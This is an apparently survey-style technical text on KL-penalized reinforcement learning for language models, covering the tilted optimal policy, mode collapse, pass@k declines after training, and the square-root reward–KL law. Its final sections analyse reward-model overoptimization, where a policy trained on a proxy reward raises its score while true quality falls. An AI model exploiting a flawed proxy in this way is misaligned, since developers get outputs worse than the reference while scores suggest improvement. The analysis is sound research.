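If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the KL-penalized problem with continuous states and actions still has exactly one optimal policy, which has the per-step tilted form. This result appears in *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues, 2023) and *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025). Bounded rewards make Q bounded, so the average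 of exp(Q/β) is finite in every state.

### As the penalty weight goes to zero

Geist and colleagues also show that, with a uniform reference over k actions, the penalty reduces the total discounted reward by at most β log k/(1 − γ). The loss therefore goes to zero as β does, but the bound can be very loose. With 50,000 tokens, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is 108, which is more than the total discounted reward of 100 that a policy would get by earning 1 at every step.

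*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a much faster rate for finite problems in which the reference policy gives every action positive probability and every state remains reachable. Apart from slower-changing factors, the loss shrinks like e^(−Δ/β), where Δ is the smallest gap in long-run reward between a best action and one that is not best. If Δ is 0.5, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces this exponential from 0.0067 to 0.000045.

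They also identify the limiting policy, which has the smallest divergence from the reference among the policies with the highest reward. The divergence in each state is weighted by how often the policy visits that state. This policy can differ from the one you get by deleting the bad actions from the reference in each state. Suppose, without discounting, that the reference policy writes either of two first tokens half the time. After the first, every continuation gets a reward of 1. After the second, only a continuation with reference probability 0.1 gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Both tokens can lead to the full reward, but as β shrinks the optimal policy chooses the first 91% of the time, because getting that reward after the second token requires more divergence from the reference.

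Jhaveri and colleagues offer a way to get the 50/50 split instead. They compute the soft values with a much smaller β than the one they use to tilt the policy, and let the ratio of the smaller β to the larger go to zero. The resulting policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among the best actions in each state. It is deliberately not optimal for either β.

With continuous actions, the limit of the soft values as β shrinks can be below the best possible reward. Jhaveri and colleagues give an example in which an action is a number between 0 and 1, only ½ earns a reward of 1, and the reference policy is uniform. The reference policy samples exactly ½ with probability zero, so the soft value is 0 at every positive β. They prove that, in general, as β shrinks, the soft values rise to the best value that actions sampled from π_ref can achieve.

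It remains unclear whether the optimal policies themselves converge in continuous problems. Log-probabilities depend on Q/β, so an error in Q that shrinks only as fast as β can still affect the policy. In the two-token example, the soft value after the second token approaches 1 but stays about 2.3β below it, which keeps the odds against that token near 10 to 1 however small β becomes.

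## What the optimum predicts about accuracy and diversity

With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(1/β), before normalization. If the reference policy is right on a prompt with probability A, the optimal policy is right with probability

A e^(1/β) / (A e^(1/β) + 1 − A).

| A | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
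|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.5% | 93.2% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 35.5% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 2.2% | over 99.99% |

The last column uses the penalty coefficient from *DeepSeekMath*. At that value, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are 72 billion times the reference policy's, so it is almost always right, even on questions the reference policy almost never answers correctly.

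The same β gives very different accuracies on easy and hard prompts. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target accuracy μ and solving for β:

1/β = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − A)/A].

Reaching 90% accuracy requires β ≈ 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and β ≈ 0.46 if it is right half the time. The KL divergence from the reference policy never exceeds −ln A, where A is the reference policy's accuracy. For A = 0.2, this limit is 1.61 nats.

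Suppose this 20% consists of two correct answers with reference probabilities 0.19 and 0.01. Their ratio stays 19:1 at every β because of the log-odds rule. The rare answer still rises from 1% to 4.7% at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct, which gives the two answers probabilities of 95% and 5%. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model.

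So the optimal policy loses variety overall because it drops wrong answers, but it keeps the same mix of correct answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also points out that higher accuracy can lower entropy without reducing diversity among correct responses.

### Is the objective to blame for lost variety?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even a perfect optimizer would often produce mode collapse, in which a model settles on one or a few of many good responses.

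Their case is strongest for graded rewards. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. If the better response is rarer under the reference policy, which one ends up more likely depends on β. They are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log reference probability.

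GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with 100 possible tokens. A common group of tokens had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, while a rarer group had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. By the formula, the policy should switch from favoring one group to favoring the other at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policy favored the common group at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10, as predicted.

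They stress that when correct answers have equal rewards, lowering β never makes a rare one more likely relative to a common one. Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. In each batch, it picks the good response z with the highest reference probability. It then gives every good response y the reward of z plus β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)], which exactly offsets the difference in reference probability. In the example with two correct answers, at β = 0.25, the rare answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.74, and the optimum gives each correct answer a probability of 48%.

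They tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. With ordinary KL-penalized training, at several values of β, all but one run ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the model already favored before this training. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers nearly equally often.

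This shows that MARA can preserve variety, but not that the ordinary runs collapsed because they reached their optimum. The exact optimum keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2 at every β, so it can explain why training fails to correct an imbalance but not why training makes it worse. A unique optimum also cannot explain why some runs settled on 2.

As a target for free-form text, MARA also has the problem described earlier for an entropy bonus over all strings. For a policy that is always correct, the new objective is a constant plus β times the policy's entropy. If only the final answer is checked, infinitely many rewordings and padded versions of a solution count as correct, so there is no optimum without a length limit. With a limit, most of the optimal policy's solutions are very long. Training may never get near such a policy, because each batch contains only samples from the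 current model, but then the formula for the target can't fully explain MARA's good results.

Its results on realistic tasks are more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward, then counted how many functionally distinct responses it gave in ten attempts. The base model averaged 4.01. Training with GRPO gave 3.96, and training with RLOO, a similar algorithm, gave 3.88. MARA averaged 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so GRPO and RLOO caused no clear loss of variety by this measure, and only MARA with forward KL showed a noticeable gain.

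In a drug-design task, at one setting of a hyperparameter, MARA found 1,235 distinct high-scoring molecules and the baseline algorithm found 1,098. At another setting, the baseline found more than MARA, 1,488 compared with 1,404.

### When a model cannot represent the target

Dymetman starts from the same formula but regards the filtered model as a good target, because it is the closest to the reference among policies that are always right. However, a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model.

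The best policy that a network can represent is the reverse-KL projection of π*, the policy q with the smallest KL(q || π*). Because this divergence averages over responses from q, it penalizes q heavily for producing responses that are unlikely under π*, and relatively little for omitting responses that are likely under π*. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets 0.1 nats of divergence from the reference at β = 0.1, and 1 nat at β = 0.01. As β shrinks, the objective therefore increasingly favors giving up variety to remove a few errors.

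Dymetman argues that this trade-off often comes up in language models. A network can easily memorize one correct answer, since it only has to make the right token likely at each position. Matching the filtered model may require coordinating choices that are far apart in the text, and for some checkers no standard model can match it exactly.

Dymetman's toy experiment has three tokens and sequences of length three, so there are 27 possible responses. The checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference policy is right about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It can't use the first token when choosing the last, so it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman optimized J by gradient ascent, computing the gradients exactly instead of sampling.

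| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At small β, the trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although a bigram model can get within 0.37. The pattern was similar for eight randomly generated reference policies.

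The limited model class explains only part of this collapse. A bigram model that chooses the first token at random and then copies the previous token is always correct and still produces three sequences. Dymetman's figures imply that the reference policy gives 000, 111 and 222 a total probability of about 18%, and 000 alone about 12%. Using all three in their reference proportions gives a KL divergence from the reference of about 1.72 nats, while always writing 000 gives about 2.16. At β = 0.1, J is 0.83 for the first policy and 0.78 for the second, so gradient ascent did not find the best bigram policy. The bigram restriction reduces the number of usable correct sequences from nine to three, but the fall from three to one must come from the optimization.

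Dymetman's control experiment supports this reading. He trained a model that can represent the filtered model, and it also collapsed at small β. Starting training from the solution for a larger β greatly reduced the collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues agree with Dymetman on the optimal policy and how it treats equally rewarded answers, and both treat KL-penalized training as an attempt to match a target distribution. They disagree about whether the target is at fault. GX-Chen and colleagues want a flatter target, while Dymetman wants to keep the filtered model as the target and measure the distance to it differently, for example with forward KL. Comparing the mix of correct answers before and after training can show which account fits a given run. In the runs with 1 and 2 the mix changed, so a narrow target can't be the whole explanation there. With graded rewards, though, GX-Chen and colleagues'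 argument works without assuming any limits on the model or the optimizer.

### A test using repeated attempts

On every training prompt with a verifiable reward, the exact optimum must be at least as likely as the reference policy to succeed at least once in k independent attempts, for every k. This prediction doesn't require sorting correct answers into kinds. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy, so J(π_ref) = A. The optimal policy maximizes J, so J(π*) is at least A, and its accuracy is at least J(π*) because the penalty is never negative. A policy with accuracy p succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p.

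This holds at every positive β. At β = 0, every optimal policy always answers correctly if the prompt has a correct answer.

Losing variety among correct answers to a prompt can't lower the model's success rate on that prompt. A model that always writes the same correct solution succeeds on the first attempt. If the chance of at least one success in k attempts falls on a training prompt, the model must have become less accurate on that prompt.

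Pass@k is the average of this success rate over a set of problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured it for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually moved ahead as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128.

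Most of these comparisons use problems the models did not train on, for which the objective makes no direct prediction. In a cleaner test, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then evaluated it on the same problems.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
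| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

The decline on the training problems amounts to about 58 problems out of 2,000. Yue and colleagues removed the KL term from this run, so its optimal policies would solve every solvable training problem on the first attempt. Instead, the model was right 42.5% of the time and had become worse on some problems. (They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off unlikely tokens, so the guarantee doesn't apply exactly, but a policy that is almost always right should stay that way under these settings.)

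The decline does not always occur. In the same study, six algorithms had pass@256 scores between 65.5% and 67.7% on the training problems, and one of them beat the base model. All six beat the base model on MATH500, an easier benchmark where it already scored 96.2%. The evidence for a decline is therefore much stronger after long training than after short training.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model at large k, so low entropy was not the only cause.

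### Lucky guesses and other objections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning. Given hundreds of attempts, a base model may guess the right answer. When both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct, trained models did better than base models at every k.

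Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read solutions by hand. They looked at the 25 hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

The objection matters more to the question of whether training improves reasoning than to a test of the optimum. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution, so the optimal policy multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. If training removes lucky guesses and keeps sound reasoning, the result may be a better model, but it is not the optimal policy for this reward.

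According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), other critics argue that the pattern appears only in specialized domains where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add a lot elsewhere. But the paper's own experiments, which include tasks outside mathematics, support the view that current training mostly preserves what the base model can solve. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe falling pass@k alongside rising pass@1 as frequent.

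### How success at large k can fall

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* concludes that shifting probability from wrong answers to correct ones can't by itself explain the reported losses. Some other process must be lowering accuracy on particular prompts.

Shared weights are one possible reason that training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@10. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart. Method 1 solves the first kind, which makes up 60% of the training set, and method 2 solves the other 40%. The reference policy uses each method half the time, so its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. The exact optimum would match the method to the problem. If the model has to use the same mix on every problem, the best policy at β = 0.04 uses method 1 on 99.3% of attempts. Pass@1 then rises to 60% and pass@10 falls to 63%.

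Yue and colleagues found this same pattern, and it appears here even though optimization doesn't fail. The proof that accuracy can't fall still applies to the average over prompts, but no longer to each prompt. Real models can usually tell problems apart to some extent, so the example exaggerates the effect. The example also differs from Dymetman's experiment, where the limitation affects the answers to a single prompt.

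*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes a related restriction, assuming that over a limited period, training changes how often a model uses each strategy but hardly changes how it carries them out. The KL penalty on responses then becomes a penalty on the mix of strategies, and the best mix multiplies each strategy's reference probability by the exponential of its average reward over β. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, then at β = 0.01 the odds in favor of the first rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The exact optimum would remove the errors within each strategy and change those odds only by a factor of 9/8.

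Hard problems also give the model little to learn from. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, and GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a correct answer. Each problem comes up about 29 times in 450 steps, so this one produces a useful group only about twice, while updates from easier problems keep changing the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise observes that the reward provides no signal on the problems that most need new reasoning. The gradient updates may also reinforce correct answers that are already common more than rare ones, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward.

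### Would another divergence help?

Minimizing reverse KL leads to "mode seeking", which means fitting one peak of a target and ignoring the others, only if the model is restricted or training is incomplete. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a target with two peaks. A single bell curve fitted by reverse KL covered only one peak, but a flexible distribution covered both, whichever direction of KL they minimized. Several researchers blame the direction of KL for lost diversity, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies this explanation to reasoning models.

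Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence doesn't change the mix of correct answers in the exact optimum, as long as f is strictly convex. The factor applied to a response's reference probability depends only on its reward, so equally rewarded answers keep their reference proportions. If another divergence improves diversity with verifiable rewards, it must do so by changing which policy is best within a restricted class or which policy training reaches.

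In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues replace the usual penalty with others that use samples from the initial policy, and report higher pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries. Training on those samples also acts as rehearsal, which helps the model retain its earlier abilities, so the gain may not come only from the shape of the divergence.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proposes penalizing only changes in the mix of correct answers, measured by the KL divergence between the two policies after each is conditioned on being correct. The filtered model is the exact optimum of this objective at every positive β, because its accuracy is perfect and its penalty is zero. The exact optimum therefore no longer trades accuracy against variety, though restricted models may still have to.

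### Does training add new answers?

The limit to the support of π_ref excludes very little for language models, and the size of β matters much more. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a million attempts. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy still gives that answer extremely rarely, but at β = 0.04 it does so almost every time. Anyone comparing the β = 0.04 policy with the reference policy would call this a new ability, so the limit does not mean, as people sometimes think, that reinforcement learning can only rearrange what a base model already does.

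In practice, researchers can only compare which problems each model solves within a limited number of samples. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, Yue and colleagues found that the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not. With so many attempts per problem, that one solution could be luck.

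They also measured how predictable the trained model's responses were under the base model. These responses were about as predictable as the base model's own most predictable ones. This check used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model, so it is weak evidence for the general claim that training adds no new reasoning.

These results suggest that the runs amplified rare correct answers far less than the optimum would, so the base model's support is unlikely to be the cause. *SAGE* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@k after changing the reference distribution to favor selected responses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

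Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, including ones it would almost never have written itself. Training can then raise the probability of those solutions directly, without first having to find them by sampling. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled version of a 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k they tested.

### A small bias toward typical text

Rewards learned from human choices create another route to lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes part of the sameness of tuned models to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar-sounding text. We can model the bias by adding α ln π_ref(y) to the true reward, where α is a small positive number. The optimal policy is then proportional to

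π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Tomihari and Sato reward a model for its own log-probability, which is the case with α = 1 and no true reward. The exponent depends on α/β, so even a slight bias can matter when β is small.

If two equally good answers have reference probabilities in the ratio 19:1 and α = 0.1, the more typical answer gets an extra reward of 0.29, so under the Bradley–Terry model raters choose it 57% of the time. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and the optimal policy's ratio becomes 361:1. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 11, and the ratio is about 10^14:1.

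With a verifiable reward, the ratio would have stayed at 19:1. Here the exact optimum becomes narrower even with an unlimited model and perfect optimization, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue for graded rewards in general.

Measuring α is difficult because typical text may also be clearer or more accurate, so a preference for it is not necessarily a bias. Estimating the bias requires comparing responses of equal quality. Length also complicates the estimate, because the log-probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by 50 nats. At α = 0.1, that would be a reward gap of 5, and raters would choose the more typical response 99% of the time. For long responses, then, either α must be much smaller or the bias must depend on something like the average log-probability per token.

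## How much reward a given divergence buys, and when the reward is wrong

The optimal policy for each β has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so these policies form a frontier against which we can compare real training runs. If the reward is only a proxy for what developers want, a similar calculation shows when further optimization starts to do harm.

### The square-root law

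Suppose that rewards under π_ref are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting by exp(r/β) gives another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and with mean μ + σ²/β. Its KL divergence from the reference is σ²/(2β²), so

gain in average reward = σ²/β = σ √(2 KL).

Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. If σ is 1, a gain of 1 requires half a nat, a gain of 2 requires 2 nats, and a gain of 4 requires 8 nats.

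The same expression limits every policy if rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that the average of exp((r − μ)/β) under π_ref is at most exp(σ²/(2β²)) for every β. (For skewed rewards, σ may then have to be larger than the standard deviation.) J(q) never exceeds β log Z, so

E_q[r] − μ ≤ β KL(q || π_ref) + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every β. The right side is smallest when β = σ/√(2 KL), where it equals σ√(2 KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a proof of this kind in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no algorithm can exceed this bound. Only a reference model whose rewards have fatter tails can raise the bound.

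For other light-tailed rewards, the law holds near KL = 0. Raising 1/β by a small δ raises the average reward by δ times the variance of the reward under the current policy, and raises the KL divergence by δ/β times that variance. The average reward therefore rises at a rate of β per nat. The variance starts at σ², so the first steps match the normal case.

In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, σ is 0.663. At β = 10 the gain is 0.046 and the law predicts 0.045. At β = 1 the gain is 0.620 and the law predicts 0.543. The law underestimates the gain because the high-reward response is rare and the variance grows as the policy shifts toward it. The error is much larger with exponential rewards of mean 1, where a divergence of 8 nats allows a gain of 10.4 and the law predicts 4. In that case the frontier eventually becomes almost linear in KL.

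Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula that is exact for any reward with an optimal policy:

gain = β [KL(π* || π_ref) + KL(π_ref || π*)].

The formula follows from writing the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z and subtracting its average under π_ref from its average under π*. At β = 1 in the three-response example, the two divergences are 0.335 and 0.284, and they add up to the gain of 0.620. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the formula as disproving the square-root law. That claim is too strong, because for normal rewards the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to σ√(2 KL).

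### Why early RLHF runs followed a square root

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with PPO. During training, the reward rose roughly linearly with √KL. They explained this with an argument that assumes small changes to the policy, and guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward.

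Suppose training multiplies each response's reference probability by 1 + εh(y), where ε is small and h averages zero under π_ref. The average reward then changes by ε times the covariance of r and h, while the KL divergence is about ε² times half the variance of h. Eliminating ε gives

gain ≈ ρ σ √(2 KL),

where ρ is the correlation between r and h under π_ref. The optimal policy changes probabilities in proportion to the reward, so its ρ is 1. A method whose ρ is 0.5 also produces a square root, but it needs four times the divergence for the same gain.

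A square-root curve is weak evidence that a run is near the optimum, because almost any smooth departure from the reference policy that raises the reward will produce one. Only the slope shows how efficient the departure is. Bai and colleagues' runs were probably far from their optimum. They used β = 0.001, and with normally distributed rewards and σ = 1 the optimal policy would be 500,000 nats from the reference. Their divergences were typically below 100 nats, where the penalty subtracts less than 0.1 points from the reward, and they suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

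The small-change argument can hold even when the divergence is tens of nats, because the total adds up small shifts over many tokens. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified model in which a response consists of independent symbols and its reward is the average of their rewards. In that model, tilting the whole response is the same as tilting each symbol slightly, though real text is not this simple.

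### When the optimized reward is a proxy

Now let R be the proxy reward that developers optimize and V the true reward. The average of V under the tilted policy is the average of V exp(R/β) under π_ref, divided by Z. Differentiating this ratio with respect to 1/β gives the average of VR minus the product of the averages of V and R, all under the current tilted policy. In other words,

rate of change of average V = covariance of V and R under the current tilted policy.

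As 1/β grows, V rises while this covariance is positive and peaks when it reaches zero on its way down. (With V = R, the rule gives the variance used above.)

Suppose three responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

| 1/β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average R | Average V | Covariance | KL (nats) |
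|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700, 0.290, 0.010 | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.183 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.448, 0.505, 0.047 | 0.599 | 0.457 | 0.136 | 0.153 |
| 1.5 | 0.318, 0.591, 0.091 | 0.773 | 0.499 | 0.022 | 0.371 |
| 2 | 0.207, 0.632, 0.161 | 0.955 | 0.471 | −0.140 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.066, 0.552, 0.382 | 1.316 | 0.170 | −0.436 | 1.590 |
| 4 | 0.015, 0.342, 0.643 | 1.628 | −0.302 | −0.454 | 2.676 |

At first the policy mostly replaces A with B, which is a real improvement, but later it mostly replaces B with C. The covariance reaches zero at 1/β ≈ 1.575, where V peaks at 0.500 and the divergence is 0.41 nats. The proxy reward rises throughout.

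This proxy would look good in ordinary tests. Under the reference policy, its correlation with the true reward is 0.80, and if we draw two different responses from that policy, the proxy ranks them correctly 95% of the time. Optimizing the proxy strongly still produces a policy worse than the reference.

In principle, developers could find the peak by collecting human ratings of responses from the current model and stopping when the ratings no longer rise with the proxy score. They could also try to predict the peak before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in V equals the covariance, under π_ref, of V with the factor exp(R/β)/Z, so developers can estimate the gain from reference samples alone. But the estimate depends on rare responses. A sample of 100 responses from this reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no C, in which case the predicted V would rise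 towards 1 as β shrinks.

Tilting preserves the relative probabilities of responses with the same proxy score, so the average true reward at each score is the same as under the reference policy. If that average never falls as the score rises, the covariance is never negative and V never declines. The exact optimum can therefore overoptimize only if higher-scoring responses have lower true reward on average over some range of scores.

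Random error in the proxy need not create such a range. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, V keeps rising because its average at a given score is a straight line with positive slope. (This does not extend to the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.)

If the error in a proxy reward R is independent of the true reward V, tilting by exp(R/β) changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by exp(V/β) would. At equal β, optimizing R instead of V therefore loses no true reward, however large the error is, provided that both optimal policies exist. There is a loss at equal KL, where with normal rewards the gain in V is the correlation between V and R times the best possible gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from optimizing a proxy grows with the size of the error and as β falls. Their formula is consistent with this conclusion but does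 not imply it, as the equal-β case shows.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured these curves for language models. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a GPT-3 policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n.

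In both cases the gold reward rose and later fell. With d = √KL, they fitted the gain in gold reward by

d(α − b d) for best-of-n, and d(α − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and b are constants fitted for each method and proxy (their paper calls b β). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose its form using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats, and then found that it also predicted the results at up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a fit to existing data.

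We can derive the best-of-n form for tilted policies under simple assumptions. Let proxy scores be normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref, and let the average true reward at score R be aR − cR², plus a constant. Tilting moves the mean score to 1/β, so the true reward gains a/β − c/β². Since 1/β = √2 d, the gain is

d(√2 a − 2c d),

which has exactly the fitted form. The first term is the square-root law, reduced by whatever part of the proxy score is unrelated to true quality. The second comes from the decline in true quality at high scores. Of course, a matching form doesn't show that these assumptions hold, and for many light-tailed rewards the same form appears as an approximation near the reference policy. Mroueh obtains an upper bound of a similar shape by assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows with the divergence, so there too the decline comes from an assumption about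 the error.

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients similarly. They attribute a reduced α to noise in the proxy, and the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b for both methods. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

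In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Gold scores on individual prompts are erratic, though, and the best of 30,000 samples, a definition of a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.

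The optimum explains the reinforcement learning curve less well. The fitted formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, whereas the tilted policy's slope there is finite, though Gao and colleagues say their formula probably fails near the origin. More importantly, they set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of runs. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always produces a response with the highest proxy score, so the curve describes policies reached during training, not a series of optima.

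In the one set of runs with penalties, a stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier. But at a given KL, the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold reward, so it acted much like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as expected from an objective that penalizes divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

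### A replication with the optimum itself

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses from the reference model for each of 128 new prompts. Besides best-of-n, they applied the tilted distribution to these samples by weighting each response by exp(R/β). This is closer to a test of the optimum than Gao and colleagues' runs because it uses no reinforcement learning. The KL divergence can reach at most ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, with this method.

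They asked how the highest gold reward along each curve depends on the number of comparisons, M. For best-of-n with the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Tilting gave nearly the same results. The data therefore rule out fast growth but, for this proxy, hardly distinguish √log M from log M. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, statistical tests favored √log M. √log M grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

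Their theory explains the slow growth as a limit on selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N independent normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The gain in true reward is therefore at most

σ √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Beyond a divergence of roughly log(pM), more optimization has nothing left to select on. This suggests developers should let the KL budget grow with the log of the amount of data.

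The theory assumes that comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset, but a reward model is useful because it generalizes to new responses. The experiment relied on that generalization, since all the test prompts were new. The theory also predicts that true reward plateaus rather than declines. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so on average a policy's true reward equals its proxy reward, and raising one raises the other. True reward can decline only if the proxy is systematically too high for some responses, such as C in the example.

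### Differences between methods and training runs

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar gap for PPO and GRPO on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model. They estimated the frontier from 10,000 reference samples per prompt. Best-of-n came close to it, but PPO and GRPO stayed well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search over training settings.

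The frontier is the same for every method, so the optimum cannot explain this gap. In the small-change formula, PPO and GRPO have a lower ρ, so much of their divergence goes into changes unrelated to the reward. KL is therefore also a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

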